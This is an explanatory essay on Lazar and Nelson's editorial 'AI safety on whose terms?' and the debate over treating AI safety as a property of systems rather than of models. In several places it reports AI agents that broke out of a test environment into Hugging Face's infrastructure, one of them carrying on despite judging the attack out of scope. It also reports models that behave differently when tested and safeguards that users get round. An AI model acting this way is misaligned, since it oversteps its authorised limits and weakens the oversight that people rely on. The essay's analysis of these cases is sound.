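# Lazar and Nelson's "AI safety on whose terms?" and the sociotechnical critique of AI safety

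## The editorial and what it claims

*AI safety on whose terms?* is a one-page editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, which *Science* published on 14 July 2023. It is about AI safety, the research field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's approach was too narrow, just as governments and companies were turning to it for answers.

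Lazar was then a professor at the Australian National University, where he ran the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab. His earlier work was mostly on the ethics of war. Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Between 2021 and 2023 she held senior posts in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including acting director. She led its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public.

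OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer large language models, the text-trained networks behind such chatbots, were spreading fast. Lazar and Nelson wrote that the big AI companies were "purportedly" investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, the staff who deal with harms from products already in use. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an AI safety summit for later that year. Lazar and Nelson argued that AI safety's "prevailing technical agenda" could not address critical questions, and concluded that *only* a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

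In a passage of the editorial quoted by Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Lazar and Nelson argued that years of research show people use unrestrained digital technologies to pursue profit and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They added, "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." This doesn't rule out technical work. The summary on the MINT Lab's website, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the target as a *narrow* technical approach and calls for research that places the risks of AI within the larger sociotechnical systems it belongs to.

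### What "sociotechnical" means

Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, coined the word "sociotechnical" around the middle of the twentieth century, from their work with English coal miners. They were interested in how work is designed and how people and machinery in a workplace affect each other. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how societies and technologies shape one another, now use the word much more broadly. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone.

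Suppose a doctor's surgery uses a chatbot to book appointments. The *model* is the trained network that turns a patient's message into a reply. The *AI system* is the model plus the booking software, the patients and receptionists who use it, and the procedures that staff follow when it fails. The *deployment context* is who uses the system, for what, where, and under which rules and safeguards. Here, the users are people trying to see a doctor, who may be old or ill, and one of the rules determines whether they can reach a human being. Caroline Green, who studies ageing and technology at Oxford, describes patients who cannot get through to a person at their surgery in Nelson and Green (2025), *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*. She says that in the worst case people stop going to the doctor. The model's replies could all be polite and accurate, so a test of the model alone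 would miss this harm.

Computer scientists can easily miss this sort of harm because they learn early to treat software as a black box with defined inputs and outputs, so that it can be used in any setting. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) warned that this habit was undermining research on fair machine learning. They listed five "traps". The most relevant here is the "framing trap", which researchers fall into when they try to guarantee a social goal such as fairness but model only part of the system needed to achieve it.

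Their example is the risk score that some American courts use before trial. A tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and its makers may promise that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure. But the score is only a recommendation, and the promise doesn't cover what judges do with it. Judges decide whether defendants go free, post bail or stay in jail, and they follow the scores inconsistently. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool recommends detention for 20% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow those recommendations but also detain one in ten of the people the tool would release in one group, that group's detention rate rises to 28% while the other's stays at 20%.

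Selbst and colleagues concluded that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, and that ascribing them to a tool apart from its setting is a category error. The sociotechnical critique of AI safety extends that argument to safety, where it is less clear that the argument holds. A risk score has no effect until a judge reads it, whereas a model that can break into computers unaided keeps some of its danger when its setting changes.

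The extension predates the editorial. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with research on fairness and on human-robot interaction. They observed that AI safety researchers did think about whole societies over long periods, but that their sociotechnical inquiry was limited to catastrophes that threaten human survival. They also found that the field had too little sense of history and too little readiness to question its own assumptions about risk. They use "AI system" more narrowly, to mean a technical system with significant automated components.

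### Three claims in one critique

It helps to pull the critique apart, because the pieces need different evidence and a reader can accept one without the others.

The *priorities claim* is that AI safety researchers and their funders attend to too few harms. The editorial makes this claim when it contrasts new money for AI safety with cuts to trust and safety teams, and when it insists on rights and democracy. Counting what researchers study can test part of the claim, but it can't settle what deserves study, which is a matter of judgement.

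The *systems claim* is that safety is a property of systems and institutions more than of models, so nobody can establish it just by training and testing a model. Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries have long held a similar view. Domino and Weedon restated the claim in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (September 2026), after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They complained that early coverage focused on the models and neglected the people who had designed and configured the test. They argued that once everyone thinks of risk as something inside a model, managing it falls to the laboratories and the technical experts who evaluate their systems.

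That leads to the *participation claim* that too few people decide what counts as safe, the issue raised in the editorial's title. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a research institute in New York, lists the editorial first and summarises it as a call to consider broader societal impacts and the values of diverse stakeholders.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A company could grant the priorities claim and add bias and privacy tests to the tests it already runs on its models, without accepting the systems claim. A developer could widen participation by asking thousands of citizens which answers they prefer, while still treating safety as purely a matter of training. Someone whose main worry is extinction can also hold the systems claim, as the AI safety researcher David Krueger did in a talk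 called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argued that safety is expensive and a common good, so companies have too little incentive to pay for it even when human survival is at stake. Alignment, meaning success in making a model pursue the aims its designers or users intend, does not remove that problem.

### The quarrel over the word "safety"

By early 2024 the critique had become part of a dispute about vocabulary. That March the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what "AI safety" should cover, and Albergotti collected objections to defining it broadly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AI makes fair loans. He said people usually do better when they think about different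 problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation focused on existential risk, asked people to be precise and to talk about deepfakes if that is what worries them.

Some also worried that conservatives might dismiss work on bioweapons as part of "woke AI" if "safety" came to include the ethnic mix of generated images. Albergotti shared this worry, and compared a broad mandate to asking the American workplace safety regulator to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions too. The comparison is a decent argument about how much one agency can do, but it has little bearing on the systems claim, which concerns how to make any one of these things safe.

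Nelson answered that the broad meaning had come first. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and company trust and safety teams had laid the foundations and had always understood safety broadly. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing and studying advanced AI, had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems, she said. American policy, as Vice President Kamala Harris had set it out in November 2023, ranged from teenagers' mental health to fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

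This is a fair history of the work, but probably not of the label. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the term of a small group concerned with catastrophe, and that people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as belonging to other fields. Andrus and colleagues, writing before any of this was in the news, also treated extinction as the distinctive concern of AI safety and inequality as that of fair machine learning. But who used the term first does not determine what a public body with that term in its name should do. On that question, the advisory committee took a position close to Nelson's. According to Data & Society, it found that a narrow view of AI safety would give an incomplete view of safe AI systems, and advised the American AI Safety Institute to treat the field as expansive.

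Yudkowsky also suspected bad faith. He said that most people who worked on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they wanted to broaden the word in order to kill off efforts to reduce that risk. Lazar's later writing shows that this suspicion fits him badly, whatever may be true of others.

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, disliked the word for nearly the opposite reason. His *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) responded to the same speech, in which Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chen granted that uniting both camps under one term was clever politics, but thought that it would narrow the remedies. He expected that officials would write standards and reporting requirements, and that nobody would challenge the constant surveillance and the decline of worker power that make AI profitable.

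He takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety and security" from white mobs, and defined it as freedom from *lawless* violence. On Murakawa's account, that definition legitimised lawful violence, and reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracies that later filled the prisons. The analogy shows how framing a demand for structural change as a matter of safety can weaken it, but not that this has happened with AI. Chen's institute evidently thought the word worth contesting, since its reading list the following year includes a brief Chen co-wrote in favour of a sociotechnical approach to AI policy.

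### What came after

On 16 and 17 November 2023 Lazar helped bring the two camps together at Stanford. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that he opened by asking for both deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a community with its own terms, texts and forums, closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On one of the community's main forums, moderators judge who is expert enough to contribute. Ahmed thought that fairness researchers could learn from how well the community was organised. Participants saw a risk that a community whose members were so alike would shut out other voices.

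Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, supported the participation claim with a formal argument from AI safety research itself. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, if a person cares about several independent things and a machine optimises only those she has measured, it will eventually make her arbitrarily badly off by her own standards, because it keeps sacrificing the unmeasured things for small gains in the measured ones. The same mathematics applies when each of those things matters to a different person, so anyone the designers leave out ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits.

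Some in the audience doubted how well this fits real systems, since the conclusion may fail when the things people care about are not independent. Even where the result holds, it shows only that designers must count everyone's interests. A well-informed designer could in principle do that without giving anyone else a say, so the participation claim needs the further premise that designers will not know, or will not care enough about, what outsiders want.

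Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), a group from both traditions that includes Krueger, followed in the same spirit with *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. The agenda cites the editorial, but most of the discussion behind it took place at a 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so Lazar and Nelson deserve little credit for it. Its fifteen proposals include liability law, support for whistleblowers, studies of AI accidents in their social context, and better methods for interpreting what models do. Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That is reasonable in a research agenda, but it excludes some of the remedies that follow most directly from the systems claim.

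Nelson has since applied the critique to alignment itself. In conversation with Green, she called what AI safety researchers do "thin alignment", a bare minimum, and proposed a "thick" kind, after the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description". Her main example is a chatbot that passes some safety testing and then becomes a companion or therapist to a lonely teenager, in some cases followed by self-harm or suicide. Nelson and Green agree that developers could have foreseen such uses. Her model for thick alignment is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. She acknowledges that the programme did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but says that years of debate allowed the international community to say almost at once that this was wrong.

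Her other recent work is mostly about who decides. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) argued that the Trump administration's supposedly hands-off AI policy is among the most interventionist American approaches to technology in a generation, because it takes the power to govern AI away from the states. In *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, October 2026), she discussed technology investors' manifestos and asked who gets to build the future.

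Readers of the editorial might not expect Lazar, who has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, to write that "AGI might kill us all". He does so in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, an overview of his lab's work from after the Hugging Face break-in, and tells readers not to dismiss the possibility because it sounds like science fiction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Preventing extinction through governance seems to him feasible and mostly a matter of political will. As a philosopher, he worries that the obvious precautions concentrate authority and could avert the worst risks at the expense of liberal democracy. So he wants decentralised governance, and work on adapting institutions that have nothing to do with AI as such.

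Lazar also holds that a safe superintelligence must robustly understand the moral reasons that apply to it and act on them, and his lab wants to train models to do this. He thinks today's language models already analyse moral problems at least as well as human experts, though they do not reliably behave accordingly. He thinks even reliable moral behaviour from each model would not be enough, because agents that are morally competent individually may still be incompetent together.

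## The theoretical case that safety belongs to systems

Lazar's worry that well-behaved agents might still go wrong together has a long history in engineering. From the 1940s, engineers looked for hazards in military hardware, and later in the Apollo spacecraft, by asking how each part might fail and what would follow. This method suited machines whose accidents began with something breaking. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe how it fell short as machines grew more complex and came to depend on software. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents. Her model is now central to system safety, the discipline of controlling hazards across a whole system, including its people and management.

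Suppose an artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. The sensor reports every ten minutes, as specified, and the pump delivers exactly what the program orders. The program calculates correctly, but its specification assumes a new reading every minute, so it keeps ordering doses based on an old reading and the patient collapses. An inspector who tested each part against its specification would have passed all three. Leveson therefore treats safety as an *emergent* property, which arises from how the parts interact and can't be found by examining them one at a time.

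### Why a reliable model is not a safe system

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies this to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe thinks the field keeps mistaking reliability for safety. Reliability is how consistently a component does what it was specified to do, so engineers can measure it on a model alone. Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

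Accuracy isn't sufficient for safety, because an accurate face recognition system can help a hostile user single out and marginalise a group, and greater accuracy makes the harm worse. Accuracy isn't necessary either. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely endangers a flight. The face recognition example is a little awkward, since it concerns misuse and Leveson's theory grew out of accidents. The pancreas example makes the same point without a hostile user. The forecast example holds only if, as Dobbe states, the rest of the system stops bad outputs from turning into hazards.

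Dobbe was responding to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. Its glossary defined a "system" as an application that combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out users, as well as remedies that act on users and organisations, such as training requirements, protocols and bans. The glossary defined "safety" mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, but it also mentioned nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and Dobbe saw room there for a broader definition. The body of the report did describe system safety properly, including organisational structures and human factors, but the executive summary did not.

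The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is closer to Dobbe in its chapter on resilience. The contributors write that risks come from a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as from the model in isolation, and that these interactions can cause harm even when technical safeguards work as intended. This claim about the sources of risk is compatible with defining safety by a model's outputs. The contributors also found little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient to AI risks are effective.

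Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety requirements come from a particular use and a general-purpose model has none. For many critical settings, Dobbe prefers simpler models that engineers can analyse, which seems sensible for an insulin pump. But the argument shows only that nobody can certify a model as safe for every purpose. It leaves open whether the model is safe for most of its actual uses.

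### One chatbot, step by step

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas turned the theory into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The example below applies its four standard steps to the doctor's surgery whose chatbot books appointments. The details are invented.

The analyst starts with *losses*, meaning harm to anything the people involved value. At the surgery, a patient might die or deteriorate for lack of care, medical details might leak, or people might give up trying to see a doctor. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a patient with urgent symptoms waiting without any clinician knowing.

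The analyst next draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The practice manager decides when the chatbot must hand a patient over to a receptionist, and receives a weekly count of completed bookings. The chatbot controls which appointment a patient gets, but receives only what the patient types. The company that supplies the chatbot can replace the model overnight, but hears from the surgery only when something breaks.

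The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. For the action "hand the patient over to a receptionist", the standard questions might produce these answers:

| How the action becomes unsafe | At the surgery |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The chatbot books a man with chest pain for the following week |
| Taking it causes the hazard | The chatbot hands over everyone who mentions pain, and urgent patients wait behind the rest |
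| It comes too early or too late | The chatbot asks fourteen questions before it offers a person |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The transfer cuts off after two minutes of ringing |

The last step is to find *loss scenarios*, the reasons why an unsafe action might happen. The man with chest pain may have typed "indigestion", and the model reasonably accepted his description. Patients may believe that a nurse reads their messages. The manager's weekly count leaves out everyone who gave up, so the figures look excellent while the hazard grows. An update may also change the model's behaviour faster than the surgery changes its rules. Rismani and colleagues added this kind of scenario to the method for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop works properly.

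The analyst uses these scenarios to write requirements. Only one of them changes the chatbot, which should ask about danger signs first. The others are that somebody should count abandoned conversations and that the surgery should keep a staffed telephone line.

STPA depends on somebody knowing which losses to look for, which is an important limit for AI. Everyone agrees that an aeroplane should not crash, but when Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators that artists use for storyboards, their list included loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which are much easier to dispute. STPA takes the list as given, so the participation claim applies again at the first step, when the losses are chosen.

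The system must also be controllable. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they could see and control little of what their models had learned. The team therefore drew its boundaries around the development process and specific uses, because "use of the demo" was too vague to analyse. A surgery's booking service is narrow enough to analyse this way, but a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users would need a separate analysis for each kind of use, including unforeseen ones. The team's three case studies, on infant sepsis, insulin and storyboards, show that an analyst can carry out the steps on AI, but they do not measure whether doing so reduces harm.

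### Boeing and the lessons of past disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Making the receptionist at the surgery check every booking would be an example. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take, they write, the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake gets the blame. People who monitor a machine without controlling it also grow complacent, which makes them bad at catching its mistakes.

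Kroll and colleagues reviewed decades of research on disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to find recurring organisational causes. The Boeing 737 MAX is their example of bad incentives. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed much of the safety work on the aircraft's new flight-control subsystem. The company told regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was sufficient evidence. But it worked differently in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

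The parallel with AI is closest in Boeing's use of evidence. Boeing took success in one setting as proof of safety in another, and a developer who offers benchmark scores as proof that a product is safe in a hospital makes the same mistake. AI developers also face pressure to ship, as Boeing did. But regulators could ground every MAX, whereas nobody can recall a model whose trained parameters thousands of people have downloaded. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which the MAX's flight-control subsystem did not do.

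Kroll and colleagues observe that rushed work, suppressed bad news and weak internal controls are widespread in the technology industry. If so, most organisations with these faults have not had a catastrophe, so studying only catastrophes cannot show how much each fault raises the odds of one. The catastrophes are still good reason to fix these faults.

Kroll and colleagues answer people who think software is too strange for such lessons by pointing to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. Kroll and colleagues think this works mainly because engineers got executives to commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of short-term pressure to ship. Where safety also runs against a company's long-term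 interests, they think the pressure for safety has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

### What a model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. They were mainly concerned with misuse, and their argument rests on what information the model has. A phishing email may only tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which is not given to the model that writes the email.

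Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for work emails, of which 10 come from phishers and are worded just like the rest. Refusing them all stops 10 phishers and turns away 990 honest users, while refusing half at random stops about 5 and turns away about 495. Any rule based on the wording alone turns away, on average, 99 honest users for each phisher it stops, and better training cannot improve that ratio, because the wording does not reveal the purpose. A filter in the recipient's mailbox can examine the links in an email. If it catches nine in ten of the malicious emails and wrongly blocks one in a hundred of the others, it stops 9 phishers and blocks about 10 honest emails.

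Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model. They granted that some outputs, such as sexual abuse images of children and memorised copyrighted text, are wrong however they are used. They also thought the argument applied less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that trick a model with hidden instructions.

At first they listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, but added that refusing *all* nudes is an acceptable tradeoff. Their concession implies that refusal can be sensible even when a model lacks the context, provided that preventing one harm outweighs turning away all the honest requests refused along with it. In the email example, one phishing attack would have to be worse than 99 refusals.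 It probably isn't, but preventing one misuse of help with a pathogen could easily justify that many refusals.

Context can also reach the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users, for example those verified through their institution, should get answers that could be used for good or harm. The proposal is only high-level, but it would give the safety system information that users cannot easily fake. An agent that builds the false login page and writes the email also has much more context than the chatbots of 2024 had. An attacker can respond by splitting up the work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites research showing that individually harmless answers can add up to something harmful.

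Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their early 2024 essay that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. They also wrote that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information they needed, and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that new models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also report that models now surpass experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. The point about laboratory work has held up better than the one about hacking, because answering benchmark questions is not the same as growing a pathogen.

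These changes mean that each request that slips through can do more harm, which strengthens the case for acting on the model. For models that anyone can download, Casper and colleagues recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether, so it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's purpose. But Casper and colleagues also made societal resilience a separate part of their research agenda, because growing misuse showed that prevention alone was insufficient. On this point they are close to Narayanan and Kapoor.

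The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had argued for such a mixture soon after the essay appeared. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe (2024) held that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment context, and that blanket statements against either do not help anyone choose. This is right, but where to intervene is a slightly different question from what safety depends on. A car's safety depends on the road and the driver, yet the best way to make it safer may still be to improve the brakes. Dobbe says that engineers can never design safety *solely* into models, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless, so the three positions on where to intervene differ mostly in emphasis.

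### Models that carry the hazard with them

The objection from misaligned agents is more serious. Großmann rejects it but quotes a blunt version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute calls extinction from AI "a live possibility" and holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

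The argument for treating safety as a property of systems is that a capable agent with bad aims has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and avoid correction in almost any setting, because these help with nearly any goal. Unlike the risk of phishing, which depends on who is making the request, this hazard would be present wherever the agent is deployed.

The weather example tacitly assumes that forecast errors have nothing to do with what pilots check, which is why pilots can cope with them. A misaligned agent, however, may misbehave precisely where its supervisors are not looking. Casper and colleagues report that behaviour which undermines human control, such as acting differently when tested, is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. In STPA terms, the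 controllers can no longer trust their feedback.

System safety has an answer to part of this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a company that runs a frontier model, and treats the model as one of several controllers, alongside the engineers and the oversight staff. The unsafe actions it lists include staff failing to replace a harmful output with one from a trusted model, and engineers' commands arriving after the model has already done the task badly. An agent also needs people to grant it access. Großmann reports that in the Hugging Face break-in, one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing it. The fault seems to lie in the agent's disposition, the influence of the other agents, and a test that let them reach the outside world.

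Großmann's own case against relying on alignment has three parts. First, people's values conflict and change, and AI may itself reshape them, so designers have no single fixed target. Second, even with a fixed target, there are hard computational limits on general procedures for proving that a model is aligned on every possible input. These are worst-case results, and they don't favor system safety, since a whole system containing the model is no easier to prove safe. The third and most useful part is that alignment does not *compose*. Agents that each follow their training can still produce bad results as a group, so somebody has to establish safety again at each level. In one experiment Großmann cites, teams of agents trained on the same ethical principles met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

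None of this shows that alignment is unnecessary. If an agent can defeat the safeguards around it, it may be safe only if its aims are good, whatever institutions surround it. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, but their evidence doesn't support going that far, because no reactor or aircraft in their history could work against its operators. Yet even the institute that puts the most weight on solving alignment wants the world to stop building AI in the meantime, which only governments and companies can do.

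### Aligning models and institutions together

Several recent proposals try to work on both at once. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) start by observing that a perfectly obedient AI system will do harm if the organisation it obeys has goals that conflict with other people's. They trace how a person's wish for connection turns into "daily active users" at a social media company, then advertising figures, and finally quarterly revenue. At each stage the institution loses some of what the person wanted.

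Edelman and colleagues' remedy is to record values together with the reasons behind them. They call values recorded this way "thick", a term they take partly from anthropology, as Nelson does. In one trial, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and their answers included considerations such as kindness and support, whereas a poll would have found two hostile camps. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It also doesn't remove the incentive for a company that depends on advertising to put revenue ahead of its users' values, even if it understands those values perfectly.

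Casper and colleagues propose more immediate measures in a companion report on AI agents. Developers should give an agent no more access than it needs, make its actions traceable to an identity, and keep the ability to interrupt it. The report spreads responsibility for this across model developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make agents safe alone. The main report, which had more than a hundred contributors, many of them from AI companies and government safety institutes, concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It argues that developers lack enough incentive and accountability to use them. Child sexual abuse imagery, the clearest case for building safety into the model, is an example. The science there is comparatively mature, and what is mainly missing is common standards, wider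 adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

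## Surveys of research, evaluations and institutions

Weak incentives may explain why developers leave known safeguards unused. Lazar and Nelson have a broader complaint, that the field studies too narrow a range of dangers. Several groups have since counted what researchers study, what developers test and which harms people report. These counts bear on the priorities claim, though some are better evidence for the systems claim.

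### Three layers of evaluation

The best-known count comes from Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) cites the editorial and proposes sorting safety tests into three layers by how much of a model's surroundings they cover.

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the three layers with misinformation. If a chatbot invents a side effect of a vaccine, a *capability* evaluation measures how often the model makes up such claims. A *human interaction* evaluation measures whether people who read the claim believe it, which depends on who they are and how clearly the product labels its answers. A *systemic impact* evaluation assesses whether such claims damage public knowledge or trust in the media, which depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist. Researchers can work on all three layers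 at once. Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" to mean only a trained model with any filters, so their capability layer covers the model, its training data and its filters, but not users.

They listed every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of on 10 October 2023. Each had to have produced results on a generative AI system, meaning one that makes text, images, audio or video. Datasets with a scoring rule and studies of users both qualified. They then coded each evaluation by type of output, kind of harm and layer.

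The evaluations one team happens to know are a weak sample. The following year, much the same group searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covering academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' own documentation. They found more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023.

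Both surveys found that few evaluations went beyond the model. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that 85.6% assessed capabilities, 5.3% human interaction and 9.1% systemic impact. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite Rauh and colleagues for matching, rounded figures for December 2023, with less than 6% covering human interaction and less than 10% covering broader context. In a collection of around 200, these shares amount to about eleven evaluations involving users and nineteen of wider effects.

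This is good evidence that safety testing in 2023 was mostly testing of models, but much weaker evidence that the field cared about the wrong harms. Of the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues found, 95 dealt with stereotypes, hateful output and similar problems, which critics accuse AI safety of neglecting. Malicious use was among the least covered areas. Any skew in the available tests was towards harms that a researcher can score by reading a model's output, not towards catastrophe.

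Even the tests for bias were narrow. Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of those 95 evaluations measured associations between occupations and two genders, while religion, disability, age and social class got little attention. They trace this partly to two 2018 benchmarks designed to study how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers reused these as general tests of bias, and others later applied the same idea to images.

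The percentages also don't measure effort. A dataset of prompts and a study that follows users for a year each count as one evaluation, although the second takes far more work. ChatGPT was barely a year old when the search ended, so there had been little time for long studies of its users to appear. The boundary between layers is also less clear than the percentages suggest. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on users, researchers can test for the pattern alone. A survey would count that test under capabilities, even though it rests on evidence about people.

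Ibrahim and colleagues still think the gap matters, because some harms, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, come from repeated use rather than from any single reply. They say practice is changing fast. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes most safety evaluations as still model-level, but offers no new count.

### What developers report about social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent survey, but it covers only part of this ground. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. It checked them for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if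 it contained no evaluation of that topic, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

Part of that difference comes from the method. The team found outside evaluations largely by searching for work on each topic, so nearly all of them were bound to contain something relevant. Developers' reports each cover a whole model, and they scored zero on every topic they left out.

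The comparison over time is more informative because it measures developers against their own past. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague remarks about bias with its most recent release. The decline isn't steady. The average score for reporting on bias rose from 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though the third-quarter figure covers only eleven models.

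Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent coverage, which interviewees attributed to companies' fear for their reputations and to such content being easier to measure. These explanations have little to do with a preoccupation with extinction. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders could do little to fill that gap because only the developers have the facts.

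The priorities claim therefore holds up fairly well as a criticism of companies, but for commercial reasons that Lazar and Nelson would recognise more readily than Yudkowsky's critics might. However, the survey can't be used to update the three-layer shares, because Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society that depend on deployment, which make up most of the two outer layers. They also excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the British institute, because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity.

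### What researchers publish

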